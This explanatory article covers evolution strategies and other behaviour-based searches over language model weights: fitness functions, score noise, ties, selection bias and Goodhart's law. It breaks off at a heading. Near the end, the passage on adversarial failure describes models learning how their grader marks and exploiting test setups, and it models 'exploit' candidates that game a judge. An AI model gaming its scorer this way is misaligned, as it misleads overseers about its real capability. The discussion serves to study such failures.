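# Designing fitness functions for behaviour-based search over language model parameters, and the risk of rewarding the wrong proxy

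## What does it mean to search a model's parameters by behaviour?

A language model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that determine how it turns a prompt into a reply. A mid-sized model has about seven billion. Most training methods calculate which way to adjust each weight to improve some objective. Behaviour-based search instead makes many altered versions of the model, scores how each one behaves on a set of prompts, and uses the scores to decide which alterations to keep or how to combine them.

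In the puzzle Countdown, the player combines a few given numbers to reach a target. For example, 49, 41 and 73 can make 17, as 49 − (73 − 41). Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, solved 10% of such puzzles when Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*. They then improved the model without working out which weights matter for arithmetic. In each round, they made 30 altered copies by adding a little random noise to every weight, scored each copy on 200 puzzles, and shifted the original weights towards the copies that scored well. The next round began from the shifted weights. After 500 rounds, the model solved 60.5% of a separate set of 2,000 puzzles.

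Each draw of noise is a perturbation, a change to the weights that is usually random and small. The 30 altered models in a round are the population, and each is a candidate. The fitness function is the rule that turns a candidate's replies into one or more scores. Papers on language models often call it the reward function.

The target behaviour here is skill at arithmetic reasoning, but the fitness function measures only points on 200 particular Countdown puzzles. A measurable score that stands in for the target behaviour is called a proxy. In a sample that Qiu and colleagues print, a correct answer in the correct format earns 1.1 points, apparently 1 for the answer and 0.1 for the format, so a candidate can gain a little from tidier layout alone. The proxy is close to the target for Countdown because a few lines of code can check the sum, but no such code exists for checking whether a model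 writes well or does no harm.

### The evolution strategies algorithm

The method in the Countdown case belongs to a family called evolution strategies (ES). In the original version, from 1965, a single parent competed with a single offspring and the better one survived, as Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, recount. Later versions move the parent by a weighted sum of all the offspring instead. Qiu and colleagues posted their version in September 2025, revised it in February 2026, and presented it at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, later that year. Write θ for the current weights and N for the population size. One round then goes as follows:

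1. Draw the noise. For each candidate n, draw a list εₙ with one random number per weight, from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. Score the candidates. Shrink the noise by a factor σ, the noise scale, add it to the weights, and run the altered model on the prompts. Its score is Rₙ = R(θ + σεₙ).
3. Standardise the scores. Subtract the population's mean score from each Rₙ and divide by the population's standard deviation. Call the result Zₙ.
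4. Update the weights: θ_new = θ + α · (1/N) · Σ Zₙεₙ, where α, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

The update moves the weights towards the noise of candidates that score above average (positive Z) and away from the noise of those that score below it (negative Z), so bad candidates also inform the update.

The candidates answer by greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word). The same weights therefore always give the same reply, so any difference between two scores comes from the weights, not from chance. To save memory, the program stores a random seed instead of the noise list, which is as long as the model itself. The seed is a single number from which the program can regenerate the noise whenever it needs to add or subtract it.

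Qiu and colleagues used N = 30, σ = 0.001 and α = 0.0005 for all seven models in the Countdown comparison, from half a billion to eight billion parameters. With 200 puzzles and 500 rounds, a run requires grading three million replies.

### One update by hand

A model with two weights is enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose θ = (0.50, −0.20), σ = 0.1 and α = 0.05, and suppose the fitness function counts correct answers out of ten. Three draws of noise might give this population:

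| Candidate | Noise ε | Altered weights θ + σε | Score R | Standardised score Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.0, 0.5) | (0.60, −0.15) | 3 | −0.93 |
| 2 | (0.2, −1.0) | (0.52, −0.30) | 4 | −0.46 |
| 3 | (−0.8, 1.5) | (0.42, −0.05) | 8 | 1.39 |

The mean score is 5, so the candidates' scores differ from it by −2, −1 and +3. The standard deviation is the square root of (4 + 1 + 9)/3, about 2.16, and dividing each difference by it gives the last column.

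For the first weight, the sum of score times noise is (−0.93 × 1.0) + (−0.46 × 0.2) + (1.39 × −0.8), or about −2.13. Dividing by 3 gives −0.71, and multiplying that by α gives a change of −0.035. For the second weight, the sum is (−0.93 × 0.5) + (−0.46 × −1.0) + (1.39 × 1.5), or about 2.08, and the same steps give a change of +0.035. The new weights are (0.465, −0.165).

These weights match none of the three candidates. They are a short distance from the old weights, roughly towards candidate 3 and away from the other two. Adding five points to every score, or doubling every score, would not change them, because the formula uses only how each candidate scored relative to the others. It does not use the unaltered model's score, so the update would still be (−0.035, +0.035) if that model had answered nine questions correctly and outscored all three candidates.

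### Why a population of 30 was a surprise

That last case is common. Dailey and colleagues tracked a seven-billion-parameter model through 500 rounds of training on Sudoku and on Countdown. Partway through, the share of candidates that beat the parent fell to zero, but the parent kept improving.

The result bears on a puzzle that Qiu and colleagues left open. Earlier work with ES used populations of 10,000 or more, on networks with at most a few million weights. In a space of seven billion dimensions, a random direction is almost always nearly perpendicular to any particular direction that would help, so 30 random directions seem far too few to guide the search. Qiu and colleagues could only suggest that fine-tuning a language model might depend on far fewer dimensions than the model has.

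Dailey and colleagues split each update into a useful part, which points in the direction of steepest improvement, and a useless remainder. In their mathematical model, increasing the number of candidates, N, doesn't change the expected size of the useful part but shrinks the remainder in proportion to 1/√N. Once the remainder is too small to do harm, adding more candidates doesn't help. In their Sudoku runs, the gain per round levelled off at about 30 candidates. When they moved the weights towards only the best of the 30, by a step of the usual length, the model improved but finished clearly behind the standard update, which averages over the candidates.

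But a population of 30 is not a minimum. In *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cho and Han (2026) examine why a population of one was enough in some earlier reports but about 30 were needed in others. They attribute most of the difference to the kind of score and to the standardising step. When scores only marked answers right or wrong and standardisation was off, a population of two was enough to improve several models on school mathematics and on sorting questions by type, but they do not conclude that two is always enough.

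### Other searches of the same kind

ES improves one set of weights over many rounds, whereas RandOpt, the procedure Gan and Isola (2026) introduce in *Neural Thickets*, uses only one. It draws a large number of perturbations at once (5,000 in one of their main runs), scores each one once on a small training set, and keeps the best K, typically 50. The K models then answer every new question separately, and RandOpt returns the most common answer. It does not average their weights. The approach depends on helpful perturbations being common near the starting point, which Gan and Isola find is true for large pretrained models. Each answer takes K times as much compute, and the method suits questions whose answers can coincide, such as a number or a category, while it is much less clear how 50 models should vote on a short story.

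Varying fewer numbers also reduces the computation the search needs. A LoRA adapter is a small set of weights added to a model whose own weights stay fixed. In place of a large weight matrix W, the adapted model uses W + BA, where B and A are two thin matrices. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows and an adapter of rank 16 (the width of the thin matrices), the search adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

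*EvoPref* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) evolves such adapters. It keeps a population of 32 and scores each on the same 256 prompts, so that no adapter gets an easier set. Adapters with better scores are more likely to become parents. Mutation adds random noise to one parent. Crossover, which happens 30% of the time, takes a weighted average of two parents' A matrices and, with the same weighting, of their B matrices. *PopuLoRA* (2026) includes other operators. One mutation adds noise to a random third of an adapter's components and copies the rest, and one crossover takes each component whole from one parent or the other.

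Breeding, unlike ES, needs good offspring because an adapter itself has to survive into the next generation. Guo and colleagues therefore make the mutations smaller if fewer than a fifth of offspring improve on their parents. Applying that rule to ES would shrink the noise in the same conditions under which Dailey and colleagues saw steady progress.

Merging combines existing models. In the simplest case, it mixes two sets of weights, θ_new = λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂, and the search is for the best λ between 0 and 1. *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* (2025) includes a brute-force version of this search as a baseline for a small image classifier, raising λ in steps of 0.00001. *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (Akiba, Shing and colleagues, 2024) gave every layer its own mixing values and searched over them with CMA-ES, a form of ES that also adapts the shape of its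 noise. It used task scores, such as accuracy on mathematics problems, as fitness and produced a Japanese-language model that could do mathematics.

Averaging the weights of two working models can produce another working model. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) attributes this mainly to shared pretraining. Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights stay close together, and the points between them tend to perform well too. Merge search has few numbers to adjust, which makes it practical for methods like CMA-ES that become very slow in high dimensions. However, it can only reach blends of what its source models already do.

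### Exploring replies instead of weights

Reinforcement learning (RL), the dominant method for this stage of training, instead explores by sampling several replies from one model, with randomness in the choice of each token, and scoring them. It then uses gradients to change the weights so that better-scoring replies become more likely. GRPO, a common variant, compares each reply's reward with the average reward of the other replies to the same prompt. The older PPO usually trains a second model to predict the reward and compares each reply's actual reward with that prediction.

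RL searches for weights whose replies score well on average. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) describes ES as searching for weights whose whole neighbourhood scores well on average, which means maximising the expected value of R(θ + σε) over random noise ε. In ES, the only random step for each candidate is the noise draw, which determines everything the candidate writes. The designer never has to decide which token in a long reply deserved the credit. Qiu and colleagues argue, from an experiment that rewarded short answers, that ES is less prone than RL to exploit a flawed score.

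ES also differs from RL in what it scores. It scores a model, so the fitness function can depend on several replies together. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses ES for this reason. It aims to make a model's direct answer to a question agree with its separate answer about its own knowledge, so the score depends on how the two replies relate. An RL designer could presumably score such pairs too, but would then have to divide the credit between the two replies.

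Both methods need a scorer. In a 2026 post on its Alignment Science Blog, the AI company Anthropic sorts the scorers in its safety benchmarks into rules (such as an exact match with a reference answer), language models that grade free-form text, and scorers that grade a whole multi-turn conversation. An LLM judge is a language model prompted to grade or compare replies. A reward model does a similar job but is specially trained on people's comparisons of pairs of replies, so that it learns to give the preferred reply the higher number. Guo and colleagues score helpfulness with a reward model, harmlessness with a safety classifier, and honesty by accuracy on 100 fixed questions.

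KL divergence, which appears throughout this literature, measures how far one model's distribution over replies has moved from another's. Suppose the original model answers a question "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, and the altered model says "yes" 90% of the time. The divergence of the altered model from the original is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), about 0.37. It would be zero if nothing had changed. RL designers often subtract a multiple of this number from the reward to keep the model close to the original. Qiu and colleagues used no such penalty in ES and measured KL divergence only afterwards, as a rough check on how much of the original behaviour remained.

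### Why interpretability researchers care

*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) defines mechanistic interpretability as reverse-engineering a trained network's computations from its internal states. Behaviour-based search instead tests the network from outside. It finds that a certain change to the weights goes with a certain change in behaviour, without first explaining why.

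Some interpretability work already proceeds in this order, with other tools. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that setting to zero the weights most closely tied to harmful replies sharply reduced such replies. Removing a random set of the same size, with weights of similar magnitude, had almost no effect, so it mattered which weights went. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) picked out 1,000 weights linked to sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, and another 1,000 linked to revising an answer on the word of a reliable source. About a third of the weights appeared in both sets, far more than in a control based on recalling facts, which suggests that the two behaviours share some machinery. (Repeating the sycophancy selection on fresh examples reproduced only 70–85% of its own set, so a third is a larger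 overlap than it sounds.)

Searching by behaviour requires someone to name the behaviour first. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) objects to the whole approach on these grounds, since weights that take part in no named behaviour are never found. The objection applies fully to fitness functions. ES is also less precise than the pruning studies, because each update changes every weight at once. It links a behaviour to a direction through billions of dimensions rather than to a small set of weights. Gan and Isola present random guessing less as a rival to other training methods than as a way to sample which behaviours lie close to the pretrained weights.

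## How does a score steer the search, and how much of it is noise?

### From replies to a weight change

In one round of ES, each candidate may generate hundreds of replies, but only one number per candidate enters the update formula. In *DART-ES* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a checker gives each reply to a mathematics problem a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The candidate's score R is its average reward over the batch (the questions for that round). Standardising R across the population gives the Z in the update formula.

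The average leaves out which questions a candidate got right. Suppose four candidates answer the same five questions:

| Candidate | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Score R | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | +1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | +1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | −1 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | −1 |

All four candidates solve question 1 and none solves question 4, so neither question affects Z. Only candidate B solves question 5, but its Z is the same as A's.

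Standardising also fixes the length of the step. The Z values always sum to zero and their squares to N, the population size. Dailey and colleagues show that the step length is therefore about α√(d/N), where α is the learning rate and d is the number of weights. The scores only affect the step's direction, so a round in which the candidates differ by luck alone moves the weights as far as one in which they differ in skill. With seven billion weights and 30 candidates, the step is about 15,000α long, but its component in the direction of steepest improvement averages at most α.

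Noise in the scores shrinks that useful part. In the simplest version of their model, the useful part averages α · s/√(s² + n²), where s is the spread in scores due to real differences between candidates and n is the spread due to noise. If noise and real differences are equally large, 71% of it remains. If noise is three times as large, 32% remains, while the useless part of the step stays the same length.

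Ranking is an alternative to standardising. *EA4LLM* (2025) includes both. Its ranking method gives the candidate with rank r out of N candidates (0 for the worst) a weight of 2r/(N − 1) − 1. For scores of 3, 4 and 8, the weights are −1, 0 and +1, while standardising gives −0.93, −0.46 and +1.39. *Beyond the Best Guess* traces ranking to an influential 2017 version of ES and standardising to Qiu and colleagues. Ranking limits the influence of one extreme score, but a lead of one question over the next candidate counts as much as a lead of fifty. Also, if the program just sorts the candidates and numbers them, two with the same score get different weights based only on their order in the list.

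### Shared questions and greedy decoding

Like the adapter search of Guo and colleagues, *EA4LLM* gives every candidate the same questions, but it draws a new random subset each round.

Scoring candidates on the same questions reduces noise more when they tend to get the same ones right. If two equally good candidates have accuracy p on B questions, and their results have correlation ρ across those questions, the difference between their scores has a variance of 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ)/B. If each candidate gets its own random questions, ρ is zero. Cho and Han measured a ρ of about 0.62 between altered copies of a seven-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where the model's accuracy was 64%. On 200 questions, the standard deviation of the difference would be 4.8 points with separate questions and 3.0 points with shared ones. Reaching 3.0 points with separate questions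 would take about 530 questions per candidate.

Greedy decoding removes the noise of randomly sampled replies, but the score can still be erratic. Dailey and colleagues moved a model's weights along a single random direction in very small steps and measured its Sudoku accuracy at each one. The accuracy jittered over distances far smaller than an ordinary perturbation. A tiny change in the weights can flip one early token, which may change the rest of the reply.

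Dailey and colleagues treat this jitter as measurement noise, although nothing in the procedure is random once the weights are fixed. Running the same candidate again gives an identical score, so a designer has to nudge the weights or change the questions to see the jitter. Larger batches reduce it. Greedy decoding also hides near misses, since a model that gives the right answer a probability of 49% and a wrong one 51% gets no credit.

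The jitter helps explain why very small perturbations work badly, since the real differences between candidates shrink with the perturbation scale σ but the jitter does not. With σ at 0.0001, Dailey and colleagues found more candidates that beat the parent than with the usual 0.001, but training made much less progress. If perturbations are too large, the curvature of the landscape obscures which directions are good. In their model, the best σ grows with the square root of the noise in the scores, so a batch large enough to halve that noise would allow perturbations about 30% smaller. When they scored the same 300 directions at several scales, the scores at large and small scales mostly correlated, even where every large perturbation was worse than the parent.

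Some versions of ES try to cancel noise by scoring each draw twice, once added to the weights and once subtracted, and using the difference between the two scores. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, found that this reduced variance on a sentiment-classification task, where both copies of the model process the same fixed text. On GSM8K it did not reliably reduce variance, and it did not improve training reward or accuracy on questions kept out of the search. Each copy writes its own chain of reasoning on GSM8K, and once the two chains diverge, their errors have less in common, so subtraction cancels less of the noise.

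### How often do candidates tie?

Right-or-wrong scoring on 16 questions allows only 17 different scores, so ties are common. In their ICML 2026 paper, Cho and Han work out how common for pairs of the added-and-subtracted kind. For each question, write +1 if only the first copy is right, −1 if only the second is, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong. The pair ties when these numbers sum to zero. If the copies are equally accurate, the sum roughly follows a bell curve centred on zero, with a variance of 2Bp(1 − p)(1 − ρ). The height of the curve at zero gives the chance of a tie:

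q ≈ 1/√(4πB · p(1 − p)(1 − ρ))

For a 1.5-billion-parameter model with B = 16, p = 0.466 and ρ = 0.424, the formula gives 0.186. Cho and Han checked it without any training, by scoring 200 pairs, and 19% of them tied. Across three model sizes and four batch sizes, the formula was off by two percentage points on average. These are the results for the seven-billion-parameter model:

| Questions in batch | Ties measured | Ties predicted | Pairs needed for a 95% chance that at least one does not tie |
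|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 49.5% | 46.9% | 5 |
| 8 | 34.0% | 33.8% | 3 |
| 16 | 22.0% | 24.0% | 2 |
| 32 | 13.0% | 16.7% | 2 |

Quadrupling the batch size halves the predicted tie rate. Ties become more frequent as accuracy approaches 0% or 100%, and as the two copies agree more often. The formula assumes that the questions are about equally hard, and can be inaccurate when they are not. If half the batch is trivial and half is impossible, accuracy is 50%, but nearly every pair ties. Measuring the tie rate directly avoids this problem and requires 6,400 replies for 200 pairs and 16 questions.

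A tied pair has a score difference of zero, so it adds nothing to the update if the differences are not standardised. In the usual version of ES, which has no pairs, tied candidates get the same Z, so the update weights their noise equally.

### Does the score explain the need for 30 candidates?

Ties alone are too rare to explain why small populations fail. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 16 questions, two pairs would both tie in only about 4% of rounds. But when Cho and Han trained with two pairs (four altered models) and standardised the differences, accuracy fell towards zero in all six combinations of three model sizes and two tasks. Without standardisation, none of the six collapsed and five improved. The smallest model did not improve on GSM8K, probably because it was too weak at the task to begin with.

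Their explanation is that standardising two numbers always gives +1 and −1, so a one-question difference within a pair moves the weights as far as a ten-question difference. Without standardising, small differences produce small steps, so the search slows down when the evidence is weak. As a compromise, Cho and Han suggest dividing by the standard deviation or a fixed minimum, whichever is larger, but they did not test this.

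Ba and colleagues found the opposite. From shortly after the start of training, standardised scores gave higher training rewards than raw scores. Both results can be right, because Ba and colleagues used 32 perturbations in their main runs, which is enough for a reasonable estimate of the spread of scores, and two pairs are too few.

They also found that the population a model needs depends on its size. After 300 rounds on GSM8K, the smoothed training reward of a half-billion-parameter model was 0.44 with a population of 8 and 0.53 with 64. For a three-billion-parameter model, the figures were 0.89 and 0.90. With a population of 8, the small model's reward had fallen from 0.48 after 100 rounds. All these runs standardised the scores, so they can't show whether the small model needed more candidates or a different treatment of its scores.

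Cho and Han's own runs support their account of the dispute over population size. But they did not measure ties or the effect of standardising in Qiu and colleagues' set-up, and they do not say which mattered more there.

Graded scores avoid ties almost entirely. Cho and Han's example is the log of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. If one candidate gives it 40% and another 45%, the scores are −0.92 and −0.80, though a right-or-wrong checker might fail both. With such a score, one pair per round can be enough. Cho and Han show that, for a fixed total number of pairs and a learning rate scaled to the population, the expected movement of the weights is about the same whether the pairs come one or thirty at a time. Their argument holds for stretches of training short enough that the landscape hardly changes. In their runs on a sentiment task with a 13-billion-parameter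 model, different population sizes also gave nearly identical curves.

To compute a graded score, the designer needs a reference answer and access to the model's probabilities. The score may also measure something other than correct reasoning, because a model can assign a higher probability to the reference answer without reasoning correctly towards it. Adding more questions will not remove that kind of systematic error.

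### Why the best candidate looks better than it is

Noise misleads a search more when the search keeps only the top scorers, because a top score is usually part skill and part luck. Suppose 1,000 candidates would each answer half of all possible questions correctly, and each takes a 100-question test. The standard error of each score is √(0.5 × 0.5/100), or 5 percentage points. The highest of 1,000 independent draws from a bell curve is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the best candidate would score about 66% on its test but 50% on new questions.

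Asking more questions reduces the error in the top score more than testing fewer candidates does. The best of 30 candidates would still appear to score about 60%, but with 400 questions the best of 1,000 would appear to score 58%.

These figures assume independent errors. When all candidates answer the same questions, an easy set raises every score and gives none of them an advantage. The winner's lead over the average is then multiplied by √(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between two candidates' errors. If every two candidates agreed as closely as Cho and Han's seven-billion-parameter pairs, a winner that is no better than the others would still lead by 10 points, down from 16.

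Real candidates differ in true accuracy, so part of a winner's lead is genuine. If true accuracy has a standard deviation of 2 points across candidates and luck adds noise with a standard deviation of 5 points, the genuine share is 2²/(2² + 5²), or 14%. If all candidates answer the same questions, as in the last example, the genuine share rises to 30%.

ES is less exposed to this in any single round because it averages over the population instead of keeping a winner. A lucky score pushes the weights only slightly in a useless direction. But if the questions never change, hundreds of rounds can fit the weights to them. RandOpt, breeding and merge search all keep top scorers, so lucky scores directly affect what they select.

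*EvoGM* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) searches for the best way to merge ten fine-tuned versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and reports scores both on the questions that guided the search and on new ones. It normally uses 200 questions for the search and 1,000 for the final test. The table compares the merged model with the original on GSM8K, MMLU-Pro (hard multiple-choice questions from many subjects) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions).

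| Task | Original: search questions | Original: new questions | Merged: search questions | Merged: new questions | Gain on search questions | Gain on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 27.1% | 20.7% | 42.9% | 22.4% | 15.8 | 1.7 |
| TruthfulQA | 46.0% | 42.5% | 54.0% | 44.1% | 8.0 | 1.6 |
| GSM8K | 25.5% | 15.5% | 49.5% | 43.4% | 24.0 | 27.9 |

The original model also did worse on the new questions, though no search had selected it, so the search questions must have been somewhat easier. Comparing gains over the original model accounts for this difference. Most of the gain disappeared on MMLU-Pro and TruthfulQA, while all of it remained on GSM8K. The MMLU-Pro search scores are all multiples of 1/70, which suggests that this search used only 70 questions. That would make its scores especially prone to luck.

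### Do the top 20 still win on new questions?

In *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) applied the same test to random guessing in weight space. For each of 18 language models, they drew 300 perturbations at each of several noise scales (six for GSM8K in almost every case). They scored every altered model on 32 questions, kept the best 20, and scored those again on 64 different questions. An altered model counted as an "expert" if its accuracy on the second set was at least 10 points above the original model's and its text was still fluent. To avoid inflating the results through the choice of noise scale, they chose each run's scale from the results of two other runs.

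On GSM8K, an average of 20% of the top 20 were experts across all 18 models, including six in which the search found none. Few models were close to that average. The share was 87% for both Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3.5-9B, 68% for the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, between 12% and 38% for five others, and 3% or less for the remaining ten.

With 32 questions, the standard error at 50% accuracy is almost 9 points. If all 300 candidates were equally good and their errors independent, the top 20 would still score about 17 points above the average, so a first-round lead of that size is weak evidence that a candidate is better.

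The second round is much better evidence, but 64 questions is still a small sample. If the candidates agree with the original model about as closely as Cho and Han's pairs agreed with each other, a candidate no better than the original would pass the 10-point bar by luck roughly 4% of the time. The ten models at 3% or less are therefore hard to distinguish from models with no experts, but luck can't explain the 87%. The bar also excludes real improvements of less than 10 points, so the share that improved at all may well be higher than 20%.

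Success also depended heavily on the task. On nine other behaviours, such as replying in French or copying the input, the share of experts averaged 1.3%.

### Scoring with fewer questions

Larger tests reduce all of this noise, but they take a lot of computation. Mencattini, Minut and colleagues (2025), in *MERGE³*, estimate that the 1,000-trial merge search of Akiba and colleagues would take more than a month on one consumer graphics card. Their method cuts the computation for scoring to about a fiftieth. In their test on a Japanese version of GSM8K, it used 2% of the questions and produced a model about as accurate as one from a search on the full set.

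The method scores each merged model on a small random subset of questions and predicts the rest. (More elaborate ways of choosing the subset did no better than random ones.) The prediction relies on item response theory, which test designers developed for exams such as the SAT. Each model has a list of abilities γ, and each question has a list of the abilities it requires, α, and a difficulty β. The chance of a correct answer is:

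P(correct) = 1/(1 + exp(−α·γ + β))

Mencattini and colleagues estimate α and β from the published results of many other models. They estimate γ for each source model by having it answer every question once. They assume that a merged model's abilities are a weighted mix of its sources' abilities, so they only have to estimate the mixing weights from its answers to the subset.

In the basic version, the final score is the average of observed and predicted accuracy, weighted by the number of questions each covers. If a merged model answers 12 of 20 questions correctly and the formula predicts 52% on the other 980, its score is 0.02 × 60% + 0.98 × 52%, or 52.2%. A second version gives the observed answers more weight. On five benchmarks, both versions were more accurate than standard estimators that don't make the mixing assumption.

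But with 2% of the questions, 98% of the basic score is prediction, which relies on the assumption that a merged model's abilities are a mix of its sources' abilities. When the source weights interfere with each other, merging can damage the model, which may then fail in ways that no such mix describes. Mencattini and colleagues acknowledge this, and reply that only merges that improve matter for the search. But the search has to identify those merges first, and it could select a bad merge that the score overrates. The score would probably underrate a merge that can do something neither source could.

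### Giving hard questions more weight

The method of Sun and colleagues makes more use of answers that the search already has. For each question, they keep a running average over the rounds, p̄, of the share of the population that solves it. Each correct answer then earns c + exp(−κp̄) points instead of one, where c and κ are constants. With c = 0.5 and κ = 2, a question that 10% of candidates solve is worth 1.32 points, and one that 90% solve is worth 0.67. In the table of four candidates at the start of this section, B would now beat A because it solved the question that the others missed. The weights therefore also break many ties.

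The method also brings back questions that only a few candidates have solved, and drops them once most candidates solve them or several rounds pass without a success. A question that no candidate solves adds nothing to any score, whatever its weight.

The gains over plain ES were consistent but modest. Average accuracy on GSM8K across five models rose from 72.1% to 73.5%, and the average over five harder mathematics benchmarks rose from 48.3% to 49.2%. On Countdown, with a 14-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 63.6% to 67.9%. On the 2024 AIME, one of the harder benchmarks, the method did worse than plain ES, scoring 30.0% against 33.3%, a difference of one answer out of 30.

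With weighting, a candidate that gains one hard question and loses one easy question scores higher, although its accuracy is the same. A rare success also gets extra weight when it comes from a lucky guess or a wrong answer key. Unequal weights also make the average noisier. With the constants above and a batch split evenly between the two kinds of question, they reduce precision as much as discarding about a tenth of the questions would. Because the method keeps bringing back hard questions, accuracy on the training batches can fall while the model improves, so only a fixed set of held-out questions can track its progress.

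## Why does pushing hard on an imperfect score backfire?

Testing on more prompts makes a score less noisy, but it can't correct a score that rewards the wrong thing. If a judge overrates confident wording, a candidate that always sounds sure of itself will score too high whether it is tested on ten prompts or ten thousand. A search that keeps the highest scorers selects for the judge's errors as well as for quality. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

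### Four ways a proxy can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial failures.

Regressional failure affects any inexact measure, because it comes from error in the score. Suppose a judge's marks for short stories are right on average but often a point too high or too low. The story with the top mark is probably both good and overrated.

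Extremal failure happens when the search reaches replies unlike those on which the proxy worked. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives length as an example. A reward model trained on data in which longer answers were always better may learn to score longer answers higher without limit. The search then produces answers far longer than anyone wants. Gao and colleagues had seen this in other experiments.

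Causal failure happens when the search raises the proxy by changing something that has no effect on the goal. For example, replies that cite sources may tend to be accurate, because a well-informed answer has more to cite. But adding citations to an answer raises any score that counts them without making the answer more accurate. Manheim and Garrabrant apply this category only to interventions, not to choosing among existing options. Weight search does both, since it chooses among candidates that are each an intervention on the model. Even if citing and accuracy are correlated across one model's replies, a perturbation can change how often the model cites without changing what it knows.

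Adversarial failure requires another agent with its own goals. The standard example, which may be a legend, is that the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras. When the measure is a score for replies, the agent would be the model, if it worked out how its grader marks and wrote its replies to score well. In 2022, Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a report from METR, an evaluation group, of leading models exploiting the test set-up instead of doing the task. A search that alters a model with random noise could also fail this way, because the altered model might have goals even though the noise has none.

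Ulurmak and Kurban warn that a symptom alone does not identify the type of failure. Overlong replies might be an extremal failure, if length helped up to a point, or a causal one, if informative replies merely happened to be long. A designer could tell these apart by padding some ordinary replies and checking whether their quality changes.

### The simplest case: selection disappoints but still helps

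Let V be a candidate's true quality, X the error in its score, and U = V + X the proxy, each measured from its average. Suppose V and X are independent and follow bell curves. We want to know the expected value of V for a candidate with a given U.

Look for a multiple k such that the remainder, V − kU, has no correlation with U. The covariance of V with U is var(V), because X is independent of V, and the variance of U is var(V) + var(X). So k has to satisfy var(V) − k(var(V) + var(X)) = 0. For bell curves like these, zero correlation means independence. Knowing U therefore says nothing about the remainder, whose average stays at zero. That leaves:

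E[V | U] = U · var(V) / (var(V) + var(X))

If quality and error have equal variances, a candidate with a proxy score of 4 has an expected true quality of 2, half its proxy score. The same formula gave the 14% genuine share of a winner's lead in the previous section, where luck was the only error. The fraction is always positive, so a higher proxy score still means higher expected quality, however hard the search selects.

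*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because Bayes' rule gives the right amount to discount each score. But discounting every score by the same fraction only corrects the forecast and doesn't change which candidate wins. The winner can change only if some candidates' scores are less reliable than others'.

### One exploit in a thousand

Now suppose that one candidate in 1,000 exploits the proxy. Its true quality is −2, but its proxy score is +6. It might have learned a phrase that the judge always rewards. The other 999 are ordinary, with true quality and error each having a standard deviation of 1.

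The table shows what happens on average when a search keeps the top scorer.

| Candidates tried | Chance of at least one exploit | Winner's proxy | Winner's true quality without exploits | Winner's true quality with exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 10% | 3.8 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 5.5 | 2.3 | −0.4 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 6.0 | 2.7 | −1.5 |

With 1,000 candidates, the chance that none is an exploit is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%, and the winner's expected quality is then 2.3. Otherwise an exploit almost always wins, since only about one ordinary candidate in 90,000 scores above 6. The winner's average quality is therefore 0.37 × 2.3 + 0.63 × (−2), or about −0.4. With 10,000 candidates, an ordinary one still wins about a tenth of searches, which keeps the average above −2.

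True quality peaks at about 70 candidates, but the proxy keeps rising, so the decline is not visible in the proxy scores. A correlation check would not reveal it either, because exploits only lower the correlation between proxy and quality across all candidates from 0.71 to 0.69.

The numbers are invented, and they depend on how uniform the exploits are. If exploits also vary, with a standard deviation of 1 in both quality and error, the last column becomes 1.1, 1.4, 0.1 and −0.9. The winning exploit is then the highest-scoring one, which is less bad than a typical exploit. If exploits were rarer, the peak would come at a larger search size.

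RandOpt and breeding keep top scorers, so the table applies to them fairly directly. ES averages over its population and never adopts an exploit whole, but standardising the scores gives an extreme one a lot of influence. If one of 30 candidates is an exploit, its standardised score is typically about 3.3. The squares of the 30 scores sum to 30, so the exploit accounts for more than a third of the total. With ranking instead, it would account for less than a tenth. A run of 500 rounds would draw about 15 such exploits. Their pushes on the parameters largely cancel if their noise points in unrelated directions, but add up if they share a direction.

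### The curves of 2022

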